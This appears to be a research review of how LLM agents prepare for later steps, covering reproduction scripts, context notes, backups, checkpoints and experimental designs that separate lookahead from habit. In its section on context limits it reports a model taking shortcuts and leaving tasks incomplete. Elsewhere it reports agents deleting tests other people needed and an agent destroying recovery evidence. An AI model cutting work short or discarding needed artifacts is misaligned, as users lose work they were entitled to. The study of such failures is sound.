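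More elaborate designs did not solve the problem. Tree of Thoughts, a form of explicit search that generates several possible continuations and scores them before choosing, used about 22 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the plain prompt and lowered success for three of the four models. Adding a second model call to criticise each proposed action did not help the step-by-step agents either, perhaps because the critic received the same history as the agent and had no direct access to the state.

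These results do not describe current systems. The researchers chose GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models, which were not trained to reason at length before answering, because developers had proposed these prompting methods for such models. They also ran each configuration only once. The study's method is more useful than its success rates, especially for showing that a model can do worse when choosing actions one by one than when planning them together.

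### Needs that only earlier evidence reveals

In the server task, the agent could read everything it needed at the start. Often an agent can't tell what information it needs until it has found something else. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 in the same material. The customer gives a name and postcode, but not the order number or the email address on the account.

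One agent asked for the missing details sixteen times and never changed the boots. Another used the name and postcode to find the account and the order in it, then looked for size-8 boots in the same material.

The agent can see at once that it needs to find the account, because the request identifies the customer. Levy and colleagues call pursuing such a need *horizontal* proactivity. The agent can identify the particular order only after finding the account, and the right replacement only after finding the order. Pursuing needs that emerge in this way is *vertical* proactivity.

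They represent a task as a *need graph*, which has a point for each piece of required information and an arrow wherever one piece has to be found before the agent can name another. The depth of a need is the number of arrows on the longest path leading to it. In the boots example:

account (depth 0) → order (depth 1) → size-8 boots in the same material (depth 2).

A need can be deep without having a long lead. When the agent finds the account, it immediately uses the result to look for the order, so the lead to the first use is zero. The same is true at the next link. An agent can therefore reach a deep need by responding to each result as it arrives, without thinking more than one step ahead. The agent needs some results again later, such as the order number when it changes the boots. Horizontal needs could have longer leads if the agent collected several of them before using any, but the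 study did not measure this.

#### Training an agent to ask

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to choose which question to ask next or to stop. They paused a recorded run, generated eight possible next questions and continued the run from each to the end. Training favoured questions whose continuations led to a correct answer. When questions tied on that measure, it favoured those whose continuations gathered the required evidence sooner.

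The trained questioner was tested on three benchmarks whose questions each require several pieces of evidence. The need graphs came from the benchmarks' own breakdowns of each question into steps. Each comparison scored two agents after both had asked the same number of questions, so that neither could score better just by asking more. That number differs between the two comparisons, which is why the trained questioner's score does too.

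| Benchmark | Same model without the training | Trained questioner | GPT-OSS-120B | Trained questioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 78.3% | 89.5% | 77.8% | 84.8% |
| StrategyQA | 78.4% | 85.5% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.2% | 93.1% | 92.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages show how much of the required evidence the agent found. Training improved the small model on all three benchmarks, and on two of them it beat GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times larger. Much of the gain was in deeper needs. Claude Opus 5, also a larger model, was given a plain prompt and found 2.9 percentage points more of the evidence on MuSiQue than the trained model did.

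The questioner also improved a customer-service agent without further training. On 25 retail tasks with a simulated customer, success rose from 13% to 34% with one version of the prompt and from 12% to 32% with another. With GPT-OSS-120B, success was 17% and 19%, and the customer had to reply more often.

#### Whether the deep needs were really hidden

The main weakness of the benchmark results is that an agent could often find a deep piece of evidence without finding the earlier ones. On MuSiQue, the pool for each question held only 20 paragraphs and a search returned five, so even a random choice would include any given paragraph a quarter of the time. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that most of the arrows in their graphs do not prevent an agent from retrieving later evidence before earlier evidence, so depth describes how the benchmark breaks down a question and not necessarily what the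 agent had to do.

One of their own examples shows the problem. The task was to find when a film is set, given the start of its title, "Meet Me in", and a clue that the rest of the title is the birthplace of the director of another film, *Gracie*. An agent is supposed to find the director, then the birthplace, then the period. In two runs the trained questioner found the last piece of evidence first, by searching for a work whose title began with the given words. In one of them it had named the wrong director.

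On MuSiQue, the trained questioner found evidence before its supposed prerequisite 5.7 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Most of the difference came from paragraphs that turned up by chance while the agent was asking about something else. The researchers ran a control that provides a baseline for such chance matches. When they replaced the questioner's questions with questions from other tasks, it found 34.7 points less of the evidence on MuSiQue. Since it normally found about 90%, it must still have found roughly half with the unrelated questions. On StrategyQA, the loss was 63.3 points.

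Another control hid the retrieved evidence from the questioner while it chose its questions. This lowered performance on MuSiQue by between 8 and 9 points and made no detectable difference on StrategyQA. The later questions on MuSiQue therefore depended on earlier results, though most of the evidence could be found without those results.

Training favoured questions for their later consequences, but it could have done so by strengthening a habit, as training on whole-run reward could. The improvement therefore shows that training can make an agent better at pursuing unstated needs, but not whether the agent evaluates later steps when it chooses a question.

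### What missing preparation shows

These failures do not show that the agents are incapable of looking ahead. An agent may skip a check because it considers the later action and wrongly predicts that the check will change nothing. In SafeActBench's single-action tasks, the full evidence always supports the action, so an agent that guessed this would be right, even though it had no way of knowing.

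Lin and colleagues also gave three of the agent configurations all the evidence for 100 single-action tasks, along with a proposed action, and asked whether the action was permitted. The agents judged 95% to 99% of the actions correctly, but they succeeded on only 28% to 52% of the same tasks when they had to find the evidence and construct the action themselves. Because they had to do both, the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from missing look-ups. But it makes it unlikely that the agents simply failed to understand the evidence.

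Changing the harness could also make agents prepare more. In a supplementary experiment, the agent had to write down unresolved questions whose answers could change its action, and then choose look-ups to answer them. It also had to cite its evidence and pass some automatic checks before submitting the action. Success on the single-action tasks rose from 52.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 58.8% to 78.6% for Qwen3.8-Flash, but fell from 32.1% to 27.5% for GLM-5.2. On tasks with several branching actions, the same procedure lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 64.4% to 32.6%.

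These look-ups would not count as anticipatory actions under the marking rules, because the harness required them. But they show that GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Flash could often work out what they needed to know, including in tasks where the models had not reliably done so on their own.

When an agent repeatedly fails to prepare, this is evidence that lookahead is unreliable with that model, harness and kind of task. Evidence that the agent lacks the capacity to look ahead would have to include failures that persist when the harness prompts it to consider what its next action depends on.

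## Conditions set up and state saved for later steps

When an agent writes a test, saves a note or copies a database, it produces something for a later step to use, whereas it can look up a fact without changing anything. In the formal planning tasks, an agent that neglected a precondition could not carry out the later action. Without tests, notes or backups, the later step is usually still possible but is harder to check, slower or more dangerous.

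### Tests and scripts written before a fix

A *reproduction script* is a short program that triggers a reported bug. Suppose a calendar program stores events for 29 February under 1 March. Before changing the code, an agent writes a script that creates such an event and prints the stored date. The script prints 1 March, confirming the bug. After editing the code, the agent runs the script again, and it prints 29 February.

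The first run is useful immediately because it confirms the report and may help the agent find the cause. It also helps the agent interpret the second run later. If the agent had written the script only after the edit, the output "29 February" could have meant either that the edit fixed the bug or that the script never triggered it. Running the script on the old code rules out the second explanation, and this is easiest before the edit.

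The script is hard to mark because the agent uses it twice. The agent's next action runs the script, so the lead to the first use is zero and a strict count would exclude it. An investigator interested in the delayed benefit has to record the second run separately and treat the script as ambiguous. A test that the agent writes before the edit and runs only afterwards, as in the migration example, is a clearer case of preparation but a less reliable check.

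Agents working on SWE-bench have a particular reason to write such scripts. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) points out that the benchmark withholds the tests that expose its bugs, so an agent has to write its own test to check for a bug.

### What the default prompts ask for

Published prompts for three open-source coding harnesses, SWE-agent, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, ask for a reproduction script. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, prints the instructions it used with SWE-agent. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) prints a SWE-bench prompt that follows the one in OpenHands. *Lita* (2025) quotes a configuration file from mini-SWE-agent, a simpler relative of SWE-agent.

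| Harness | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Create a script that reproduces the error and run it | Run the script again and consider edge cases |
| OpenHands | Look at the existing tests, write a minimal script, confirm that it reproduces the issue and adjust it if necessary | Run the script again and add edge cases |
| mini-SWE-agent | Create a script that reproduces the issue | Run the script again and test edge cases |

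The marking rules therefore exclude a script that an agent writes under one of these prompts. The SWE-agent prompt even influences what kind of test the agent writes. It tells the agent that the test files already contain all the necessary changes, so a separate, temporary script is the obvious choice.

Much of the test writing that Chen and colleagues measured with mini-SWE-agent may also have been in response to instructions in the prompt. They describe the default prompt as briefly recommending tests of edge cases and otherwise leaving the decision to the model. But the recommendation they quote is word for word the fifth step of the workflow in *Lita*, and the second step of that workflow is to create a reproduction script. The public runs may have used a different configuration file. If their prompt contained the whole workflow, though, the surprising result would be GPT-5.2's test-writing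 rate of 2.4%.

In some systems, the model has even less choice. MarsCode Agent, one of the systems in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, includes a separate agent assigned to write reproduction scripts.

*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared systems with a fixed workflow to systems that let the model decide what to do next. The second group wrote reproduction scripts less often, in fewer than 80% of tasks, except for OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The count was generous because it included any new Python file that these agents ran, even if it failed to trigger the bug. The models are also old. These systems' prompts can still include an instruction to write a script, so even in this group the rate does not measure unprompted preparation.

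### Which order agents choose

*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano et al., 2026) tested how much the order of work depends on the prompt. The study ran Google's bug-fixing agent, Passerine, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 120 bugs that people had reported inside Google. The agent attempted each bug 20 times under each prompt, with up to 25 steps per attempt. Every prompt included an instruction to analyse the cause and write a plan before editing any file.

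| Instructions | Runs that edited a test file | Runs that edited a test file first | Patches whose fix passed the developers' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fix | 25.6% | 2.3% | – |
| Write a fix and a test, in any order | 43.8% | 24.5% | 18% |
| Write the test first | 55.7% | 78.7% | 17% |
| Write the fix first | 54.3% | 4.2% | 18% |

The third column covers only runs that edited at least one file. The agent could search, view and edit files and run tests, but it had no general command line, so it could not run improvised checks that a count of test files would miss.

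When the prompt told the agent to include a test in its plan but left the order open, the agent started with a test in about a quarter of these runs. Only the timing was its own choice. It almost never started with a test when the prompt asked only for a fix, but did so in 78.7% of runs when explicitly told to write the test first. The order of work in a log is therefore weak evidence about the agent until the investigator has read the prompt.

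Cheng and colleagues suggest that the agent was confident enough in its first explanation of the bug to start with the fix and use the test to confirm it. An agent that looked ahead could make the same choice if it expected the fix to work, so the low rate does not show that the agent did not look ahead.

The order made no visible difference to the quality of the fixes. When the agent had to write its own test first, 17% of the fixes passed the developers' test, which the agent never had access to, compared with 18% in each of the other two conditions.

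A working test was still associated with a correct fix. Among patches with a test that failed on the old code and passed on the new code, 48% also had a fix that passed the developers' test under the test-first instructions, compared with 43% under the fix-first instructions. This does not show that the tests improved the fixes, since a bug that is easy to reproduce may also be easy to fix. The harness can also run a finished test on the old code after the agent has stopped, so the before-and-after comparison doesn't require the agent to write the test early.

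In one of the most common failures, the agent wrote a test but deleted it before finishing because it regarded the test as temporary. The test may have helped the agent check its own work later in the run, but developers at Google needed it afterwards because they wanted a test with each fix.

### Whether agents use the tests later

An agent has to run the same script at least twice to compare the old code with the new. In the public SWE-bench runs, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 1.44 runs per new test file on tasks the agents solved and 1.69 on tasks they did not, so many files ran at most once. The true averages may be somewhat higher, because a command that ran several files counted as a single run.

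The contents of the files also suggest that agents often wrote them for immediate use. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved and wrote tests for, it wrote about 20 statements per task that print a value and about 5 that check a value automatically. Printing a value lets the agent inspect the program straight away. But the agent can also compare the printed value with a later one, as in the calendar example, so the type of statement alone doesn't show why the agent wrote it.

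The number of solved tasks changed little when the researchers changed the prompts. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same when the prompt asked for test files, because the model solved 27 new tasks but failed 27 that it had solved before. The researchers ran each task only once per prompt, so ordinary variation between runs could explain these changes.

Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and processed 49% fewer input tokens when the prompt told it not to write new tests. The 95% interval for the change in its success rate runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so writing tests may have raised the success rate by several points, or it may have used many tokens with little or no benefit.

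### Notes written before memory runs out

A model's *context window* is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can process at once. During a run, the window fills up with the instructions, the model's output and the results of its actions. The harness then has to remove or summarise older material, or the run ends.

Suppose a context window holds 200,000 tokens and each action adds about 4,000, so the window fills after about 50 actions. An agent learns at action 6 that a customer wants prices in euros. It may need this information at action 60, after the harness has removed the customer's message. If the agent saves the information in a file at action 45 and uses the file at action 60, the note has a lead of 14, the number of actions in between.

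The note is much less useful if the original message is still in the context window at action 60. An investigator therefore needs to know what the harness removed, and when, to identify the note's benefit. An ordinary list of actions may not include this information.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes notes of this kind. In Devin, the company's coding agent, Sonnet 4.5 frequently wrote summaries to files such as `SUMMARY.md` and `CHANGELOG.md` without being prompted to, and it did so more often near the end of its context window. Cognition says the notes were both for the user and for the model's own later reference, so some of them may have been ordinary reports.

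When Cognition relied on the model's notes instead of Devin's own system for summarising earlier work, performance fell. The model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. According to Cognition, it did not know "what it might need to know in the future". It also sometimes used more tokens to write summaries than to solve the problem.

Stored notes can help when the harness supports them. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced a memory tool, which lets a model save files outside the context window, and a function that automatically clears old tool results. In an internal test on search tasks, the clearing function alone improved performance by 29%, and the two together by 39%. The announcement does not describe how much the prompt told the model to save, so the additional improvement is evidence that notes can be useful, but not that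 the model chose them with later steps in mind.

### A future limit or a present cue

Sonnet 4.5 also tended to take shortcuts or leave tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window, even when it had plenty of room. Cognition found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that these wrong estimates were very precise. Reminders at the beginning of the prompt were not enough to stop the model from finishing early, so the company added more at the end.

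Cognition had more success when it enabled a context window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts.

The size of the enabled window must have affected whether the model rushed, since the length of the conversation alone cannot explain the difference. After 150,000 tokens, a model with a 200,000-token window has 50,000 left. With the larger window enabled, it appears to have 850,000 left at the same point, although Devin will still stop at 200,000.

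The model may have represented a future limit and adjusted its actions to it, which would be a form of lookahead. The wrong estimates are not evidence against this interpretation, since an agent that looks ahead but underestimates its remaining space would also finish too early.

The other interpretation is that training taught the model to wrap up in response to a present cue, such as a low count of remaining tokens in its input. Enabling the larger window would have removed that cue, so this explanation fits the result equally well.

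Cognition does not report whether Devin showed the model a token count. Anthropic's announcement describes Sonnet 4.5 as having "built-in context awareness" that tracks the available tokens throughout a conversation, but does not explain how the model obtains the number. The model presumably received some information about the larger window, because the conversation was otherwise the same. But if it had an accurate count, its consistent underestimates are hard to explain.

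The poor content of the notes fits a habit of writing summaries when space is short, since an agent that considered its later steps should at least have preserved the details of the task. Poor lookahead could also have produced them. Cognition also noticed that the model ran many tool calls in parallel early in a conversation and became more cautious near the limit. An agent that predicted how much text the calls would return might behave this way, but so might one that always makes fewer calls when space is short. Cognition attributes both the notes and the caution to training, and training on the reward for whole runs could have strengthened either lookahead or a habit.

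The evidence is limited. Cognition gives no counts of notes or early finishes, and it does not say whether the larger context window also reduced the note-writing. The company was announcing a new version of its product, although much of what it reports about the notes is unflattering. Sonnet 4.5 is a year old, and newer models may estimate their remaining context differently or write more complete notes.

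### Backups and automatic checkpoints

Many harnesses save copies of an agent's state without the model deciding to. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists LangGraph, Cursor, Claude Code and Google ADK among the systems that let an operator return an agent to an earlier checkpoint.

The marking rules exclude these checkpoints from the count, but a checkpoint can also make a missing backup weaker evidence that the agent failed to look ahead. If the harness has already saved every project file, copying them again adds little protection, so an agent that knows about the checkpoint may consider the risk and reasonably decide not to make its own copy.

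But a checkpoint restores only the agent's local state and cannot undo the agent's actions on outside services. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent transfers $500 and then crashes. The harness returns it to a point before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the second request as a new payment. The researchers tested this kind of failure in Claude Code, using the model Qwen3-32B and simulated outside services. All 10 runs that returned to a checkpoint repeated an action that had already taken effect, compared with none of 10 runs without a checkpoint.

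An agent's own backups are therefore most informative about lookahead when checkpoints do not cover what it is about to change, such as a live database or a published page.

### A database opened without a copy

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, describe an agent that failed to make a backup it needed. Its task was to recover data from a damaged SQLite database. SQLite, a common database program, can keep recent changes in a second file, the write-ahead log, before merging them into the main file. The agent opened the only copy of the database without first copying the log, which altered the evidence it was supposed to recover.

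Opening the main file to gather information could also destroy information. When SQLite opens the file, it can apply the changes in the log and then delete the log, which may be the only file with the missing data.

As with a skipped look-up, the agent may have looked ahead but wrongly expected that opening the database would change nothing. A habit of backing up databases might not have prevented the problem, because copying only the main file would leave the log unprotected. Copying the log without any prompt or rule is therefore better evidence of lookahead than copying the main file, as with the decryption key in the earlier migration example.

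Agarwal and Jain added a rule to the harness to prevent this failure. When the task description contains words such as "corrupt", "damaged" or "recover", the rule blocks commands that would open or repair the database until the agent has copied both the main file and the log. With each refusal, the agent receives instructions to copy the files, work on the copy and use only read-only tools on the original. An early version of the rule missed databases opened through Python. Thupakula found a similar gap in the detection of file edits.

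The researchers developed eight such groups of rules by studying failed runs. Another group stops an agent from deleting a website or resetting its files once a test has shown that the site works. The agent may regard these actions as cleaning up, but the final evaluation requires the site. As with the deleted tests at Google, tidying at the end of a run removes something that somebody else will need.

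The researchers tested the rules by running Terra, a mid-priced version of GPT-5.6, on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. One comparison group had no added rules. In another, whenever a rule would have been triggered, the model instead received general advice to review its work.

| Condition | Database recovery: successful attempts | All tasks covered by the rules: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
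| No added rules | 3 of 4 | 11 of 28 |
| General advice at the same moments | 2 of 4 | 10 of 28 |
| Real rules | 4 of 4 | 17 of 28 |

With the real rules, the agent made a complete copy before opening the database in all four recovery attempts. But the difference from the group without rules is only one attempt, which is almost no evidence about whether the copies improved success. The general advice also never blocked a command, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the refusal from that of the instructions that came with it.

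Across all the covered tasks, the real rules raised success by 25 percentage points compared with the general advice (95% interval 7.1 to 46.4, *p* = 0.061), which is a stronger but still uncertain result. Agarwal and Jain co-founded the company that develops the software for running these rules.

When the rules are in place, copying a database shows that an agent can follow the instruction, but it is little evidence that the agent anticipated the danger. The agents' behavior without the rules is therefore more relevant to lookahead. In 11 of the 24 attempts that the researchers could classify automatically, agents without added rules took the protective or checking step that the rules would have required. Half of the 24 attempts involved keeping a server running, so this figure is not a backup rate, and the paper does not report how often these agents copied a database on their own.

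### Counting backups before risky commands

A count of an agent's backups should include work saved with Git, a program that records versions of a project, as well as copied files. A *commit* stores a version that the agent can return to later, and a *stash* sets unfinished changes aside. Both can protect against a later mistake, although neither protects a database on another server. They often have an immediate use too. A task may require a commit as its final product, and an agent may stash its changes only because it needs a clean copy of the project for its next command.

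The definition of an opportunity can change the result considerably, as an invented example shows. Suppose a set of logs contains 200 commands that could destroy data, and the agent made a suitable copy before 30 of them, or 15%. An automatic checkpoint already protected the data in 120 cases, and all 30 copies came before the other 80 commands. The project's instructions required a copy before 20 of those 80, and the agent made one before 16. Of the remaining 60 commands, which had no checkpoint and no instruction, the agent made a copy before 14, or 23%.

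The investigator should also check what each copy contains. In the SQLite case, an investigator who counts backups by file name could record a copy of the main file as a successful backup, even though the agent could still lose the data in the log.

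## Experiments that separate lookahead from habit

In ordinary logs, the cue for a habit and the need for preparation usually appear together. Most tasks that mention a database migration also put data at risk, so an agent that responds to the word "migration" and an agent that considers the risk will make the same backups. An experimenter can tell these agents apart by changing either the cue or the need while keeping the other fixed.

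Psychologists separate lookahead from habit with *devaluation* experiments, which Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* An animal learns to press two levers, each for a different flavour of food. The experimenter then spoils one flavour, for example by pairing it with illness in another setting, and returns the animal to the levers without delivering any food, so that it can't learn the lever's new value by experience. If the animal presses because of the food it expects, it should now avoid the lever for the spoiled flavour, but if it relies on stored value, it should treat both levers as before.

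### Six designs

The same reasoning leads to six designs for language-model agents. The table uses backups before a migration as the example and starts with the design whose results are easiest to interpret.

| Change | Prediction of lookahead | Prediction of habit | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the later need but keep the opening situation alike | Backups become rare | Backups stay about as common | The wording that announces the need may be the cue |
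| Keep the need but use new tools, names and rules | The agent still prepares | Preparation disappears | The agent may not understand the new rules |
| Raise the cost of preparing | The agent stops when the cost exceeds the expected loss | The cost makes little difference | The agent may misjudge the risk |
| Make the usual preparation harmful | The agent avoids it or protects the data in another way | The agent prepares as usual | A warning may work as an instruction |
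| Lengthen the lead from 1 to 3, 6 and 12 steps | The agent prepares up to the limit of its lookahead | The lead makes little difference | Longer leads also make it easier to forget or lose track |
| Make preparation impossible | The agent changes its route | The agent tries to prepare, then continues as usual | An error message may trigger a learned fallback |

Removing the need for preparation comes first because it leaves the task as familiar and difficult as before. New tools and rules can eliminate more habits, so success with them is stronger evidence of lookahead, but failure is harder to interpret. Checking first that the agent can carry out each step when told to reduces this problem. Arghal and colleagues ran capability tests before their maze experiments for this reason.

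### A database task in two versions

Suppose an agent works on a shop's customer database in two versions of a task. In both, it begins by listing the tables and counting duplicate customers. In one, it then runs a migration that merges the duplicates and deletes the old records. In the other, it has read-only access and writes a report about the duplicates.

The instructions describe the final step from the start, so the agent can learn whether it needs a backup before it is too late to make one. Neither version mentions backups, and the harness saves no checkpoints. Copying the database takes two minutes, so the agent has some reason to avoid an unnecessary backup.

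The investigator starts every run from the same state and assigns the version at random. A backup counts if the agent makes it before the final step. The person who labels the logs should not see the instructions or the final step, so that hindsight doesn't bias the labels.

Here are two invented results, with 100 runs of each version:

| | Backups before the migration | Backups before the report | Difference | 95% interval |
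|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 62 | 54 | 8 points | About −6 to 22 |
| Result B | 62 | 15 | 47 points | About 35 to 59 |

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two backup rates and *n* is the number of runs per version, the interval is

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

In result A, the agent made a backup in more than half of the runs that didn't need one. Most of its backups therefore seem to have little to do with the migration. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the data don't show that needing a backup affected how often the agent made one, but they don't rule out a difference of 20 points.

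In result B, the difference between the versions accounts for about three-quarters of the backups made before the migration, so a fixed habit of copying every database can't be the main explanation. This doesn't establish lookahead, because the versions differ in wording as well as in what the agent needs. The result also doesn't show how the agent would behave in other tasks or with another harness.

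The migration version alone would have produced 62 backups whether the agent was looking ahead or acting from habit. Comparing different agents on that version would not help much, because their working styles differ regardless of what the task requires. These styles are also hard to change. *AgentHabit* (2026) profiled 18 models on 23 aspects of behaviour and found that training a model on another model's runs left much of its original profile intact. It is therefore safer to compare the same agent across versions of the task.

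Labeling errors also shrink the measured difference. If the detector is equally accurate on both versions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, a true difference of 47 points would be measured as about 33.

#### How many runs

The investigator should choose the number of runs before seeing any results, based on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude zero, each version needs roughly

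*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Distinguishing a rate of 60% from one of 40% takes about 94 runs per version, so 100 is a reasonable choice if a difference of 20 points matters. Distinguishing 62% from 54% takes about 590 runs per version. For 62% and 15%, the formula gives only 13, but the approximation is poor with so few runs, so 30 would be safer.

These numbers assume independent runs. If the 100 runs consist of five attempts at each of 20 tasks, and attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or 45, independent runs. Running both versions of every task and comparing the two within each task recovers some of the lost information. Repeating a single task 100 times avoids the calculation but supports a conclusion only about that task.

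*RippleCP* (2026) compares matched runs of coding agents and shows why a single pair is not enough. The agents' choices vary at random and the researchers could not fix the random seed, so the difference between two matched runs could change sign when the runs were repeated. The researchers repeated the unstable comparisons, resampled whole tasks to estimate the uncertainty, and kept the contrary results.

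### Removing familiar names

Researchers have used the second design mainly on formal planning problems. In Blocksworld, an old test problem, a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks by legal moves. "Mystery" versions of Blocksworld keep the problem's structure but replace the meaningful names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, renames the action "stack" to "act3" and the relation "on" to "pred7", and the prompt doesn't tell the model that the names have changed.

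*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) reports that performance collapsed on a renamed version of the problem when the models wrote the plans themselves, which suggests that they had partly memorised the original. Renaming reduced performance only slightly when the models just translated the problem into a formal language for a separate program to solve. The models could therefore still represent the renamed rules but had difficulty planning with them.

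Newer models lose a smaller share of their performance when names are obscured. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with the standard names and none with obscured names, while GPT-5 solved 205 with the standard names and 152 with obscured ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed only a modest gap, but it used many more reasoning tokens on the obscured tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

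Habits tied to the familiar names can't explain GPT-5's 152 solutions to the renamed tasks, but habits tied to the underlying structure might, because renaming leaves that structure unchanged. Gemini recognised four of the renamed domains in its written reasoning, so earlier exposure may still have helped it. These tasks also require a complete plan, whereas an agent in an ordinary run has to notice for itself that preparation would be useful.

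### Costs and harms

An agent that evaluates outcomes should stop preparing when preparation takes longer than the time it is expected to save. In the earlier migration example, the expected loss was 18 minutes without a copy and 0.3 minutes to restore from one, so making a copy is worthwhile only if it takes less than 17.7 minutes. An investigator could set the copying time to 2, 10 and 30 minutes and expect backups at the first two settings but not the third. If the backup rate instead falls steadily as copying time increases, the agent may simply tend to avoid slow commands.

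Predicting the turning point requires knowing how much a saved state helps. *RippleCP* measures this by running an agent twice from the same point, once with a new checkpoint and once without, until both runs meet the same failure. Both then recover, and the researchers compare the resources each run used. Creating a checkpoint took an average of 4.38 seconds, and restoring one took 9.69. With those times and a 5% chance of failure, a checkpoint would save time on average only if redoing the work took more than about 97 seconds.

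The agent may estimate the risk differently from the investigator. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), which studies how agents explore when they must give something up to get information, concludes that well-calibrated prior probabilities are key to sensible choices. An agent that overestimates the chance of a failed migration will back up too often even if it looks ahead. The investigator should therefore state the probability in the task, or test only whether the backup rate moves in the right direction.

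*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether models avoid a usually helpful action when it would be harmful. Its prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether a log file started out locked. Moving the file helped complete the task if it was unlocked but broke a rule if it was locked. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 18 of 114 pairs and the locked file in 4. Qwen3.5-9B moved them in 31 and 9 of 104 pairs, respectively. The lock therefore affected what the models did, but they usually left the file alone even when it was unlocked, so their low rate of harmful moves is only weak evidence of lookahead. The lock had a larger effect when the models reasoned in writing.

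A model could manage this by avoiding any file the text describes as locked. The researchers therefore built further pairs in which the lock changed once before the decision, so the opening description contradicted the current state. This helps guard against simple cues, though moving a file does not itself prepare for a later step.

An experiment with database backups could likewise require the agent to combine separate facts to predict the harm. If the server has 10 gigabytes of free space and the database takes up 12, copying it there will fill the disk and stop the shop's website. An agent that looks ahead should find somewhere else to save the copy. Telling the agent "do not copy the database to this server" would test only whether it follows instructions.

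### Longer leads and blocked preparations

Lengthening the lead should change the number of steps between preparation and use, and little else. One way to do this is to give every version 12 routine steps and place the migration after 1, 3, 6 or 12 of them, so that the total amount of work stays the same.

The results are still hard to interpret because a habit trained on whole-run reward can produce an equally strong preference for preparing at every lead, and so can looking far ahead. A sharp drop between 3 and 6 steps could mark the limit of the agent's lookahead. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* proposes such a limit for people, who may simulate a few steps and then rely on stored values for the rest. On that account, an agent can use both lookahead and habit in the same decision, and the balance depends on how many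 steps ahead it plans.

A drop can also occur because the agent loses track of what it intended to do. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents given a plan written by the same model carried out its steps in order. On Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 did so in 73.3% of runs with the shortest plans and 5.9% of runs with plans longer than ten steps. An agent could therefore recognise a distant need, decide to prepare for it and then fail to do so.

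*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4's average score for finding a route fell as the goal got farther away, from 0.99 at one step to 0.82 at two and 0.55 at three. The models are old, and the task required a written answer instead of a series of actions.

The experimenter could make preparation impossible by refusing every attempt to copy the database. An agent that considers the migration might then ask the owner for help or run the migration in smaller, reversible parts. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose a related test that injects different kinds of errors into tool results. They classify an agent that repeats the failed call as model-free and one that identifies the error and changes its strategy as model-based.

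That classification overrates the agent that changes strategy, because training can teach a different response to each kind of error. The experiment is more informative if the agent learns from the project's documentation, before it tries anything, that it can't make a copy. Many agents may still continue, as they did in SafeActBench when a decisive record was missing.

### When the environment changes during a run

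*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test of mental flexibility. Agents handled scheduling requests with three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which was reliable at a time. The reliable group changed at certain points without warning, so an agent could discover the change only when its calls failed.

Each run split into branches after a shared history. In one branch the reliable group stayed the same, in another it changed back to an earlier group, and in a third it changed to a group that had never worked before. Comparing the branches separates the effect of the change from the effect of a long run. The table compares the branch without a change to the branch with a new group, after the first split.

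| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, new reliable group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

The three weaker models often settled into a routine and kept following it after it stopped working. GPT-5.5 did better largely because it called several groups in the same turn. After the change to a new group, it called all three in about half of its turns. Extra calls carried no penalty, so this precaution was effective and didn't require predicting which group would work.

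Ye then told the agents to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch after a failure. A combined measure of how consistently the calls went to the reliable group rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It barely changed for the other two. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could therefore follow the changes but didn't do so reliably on their own.

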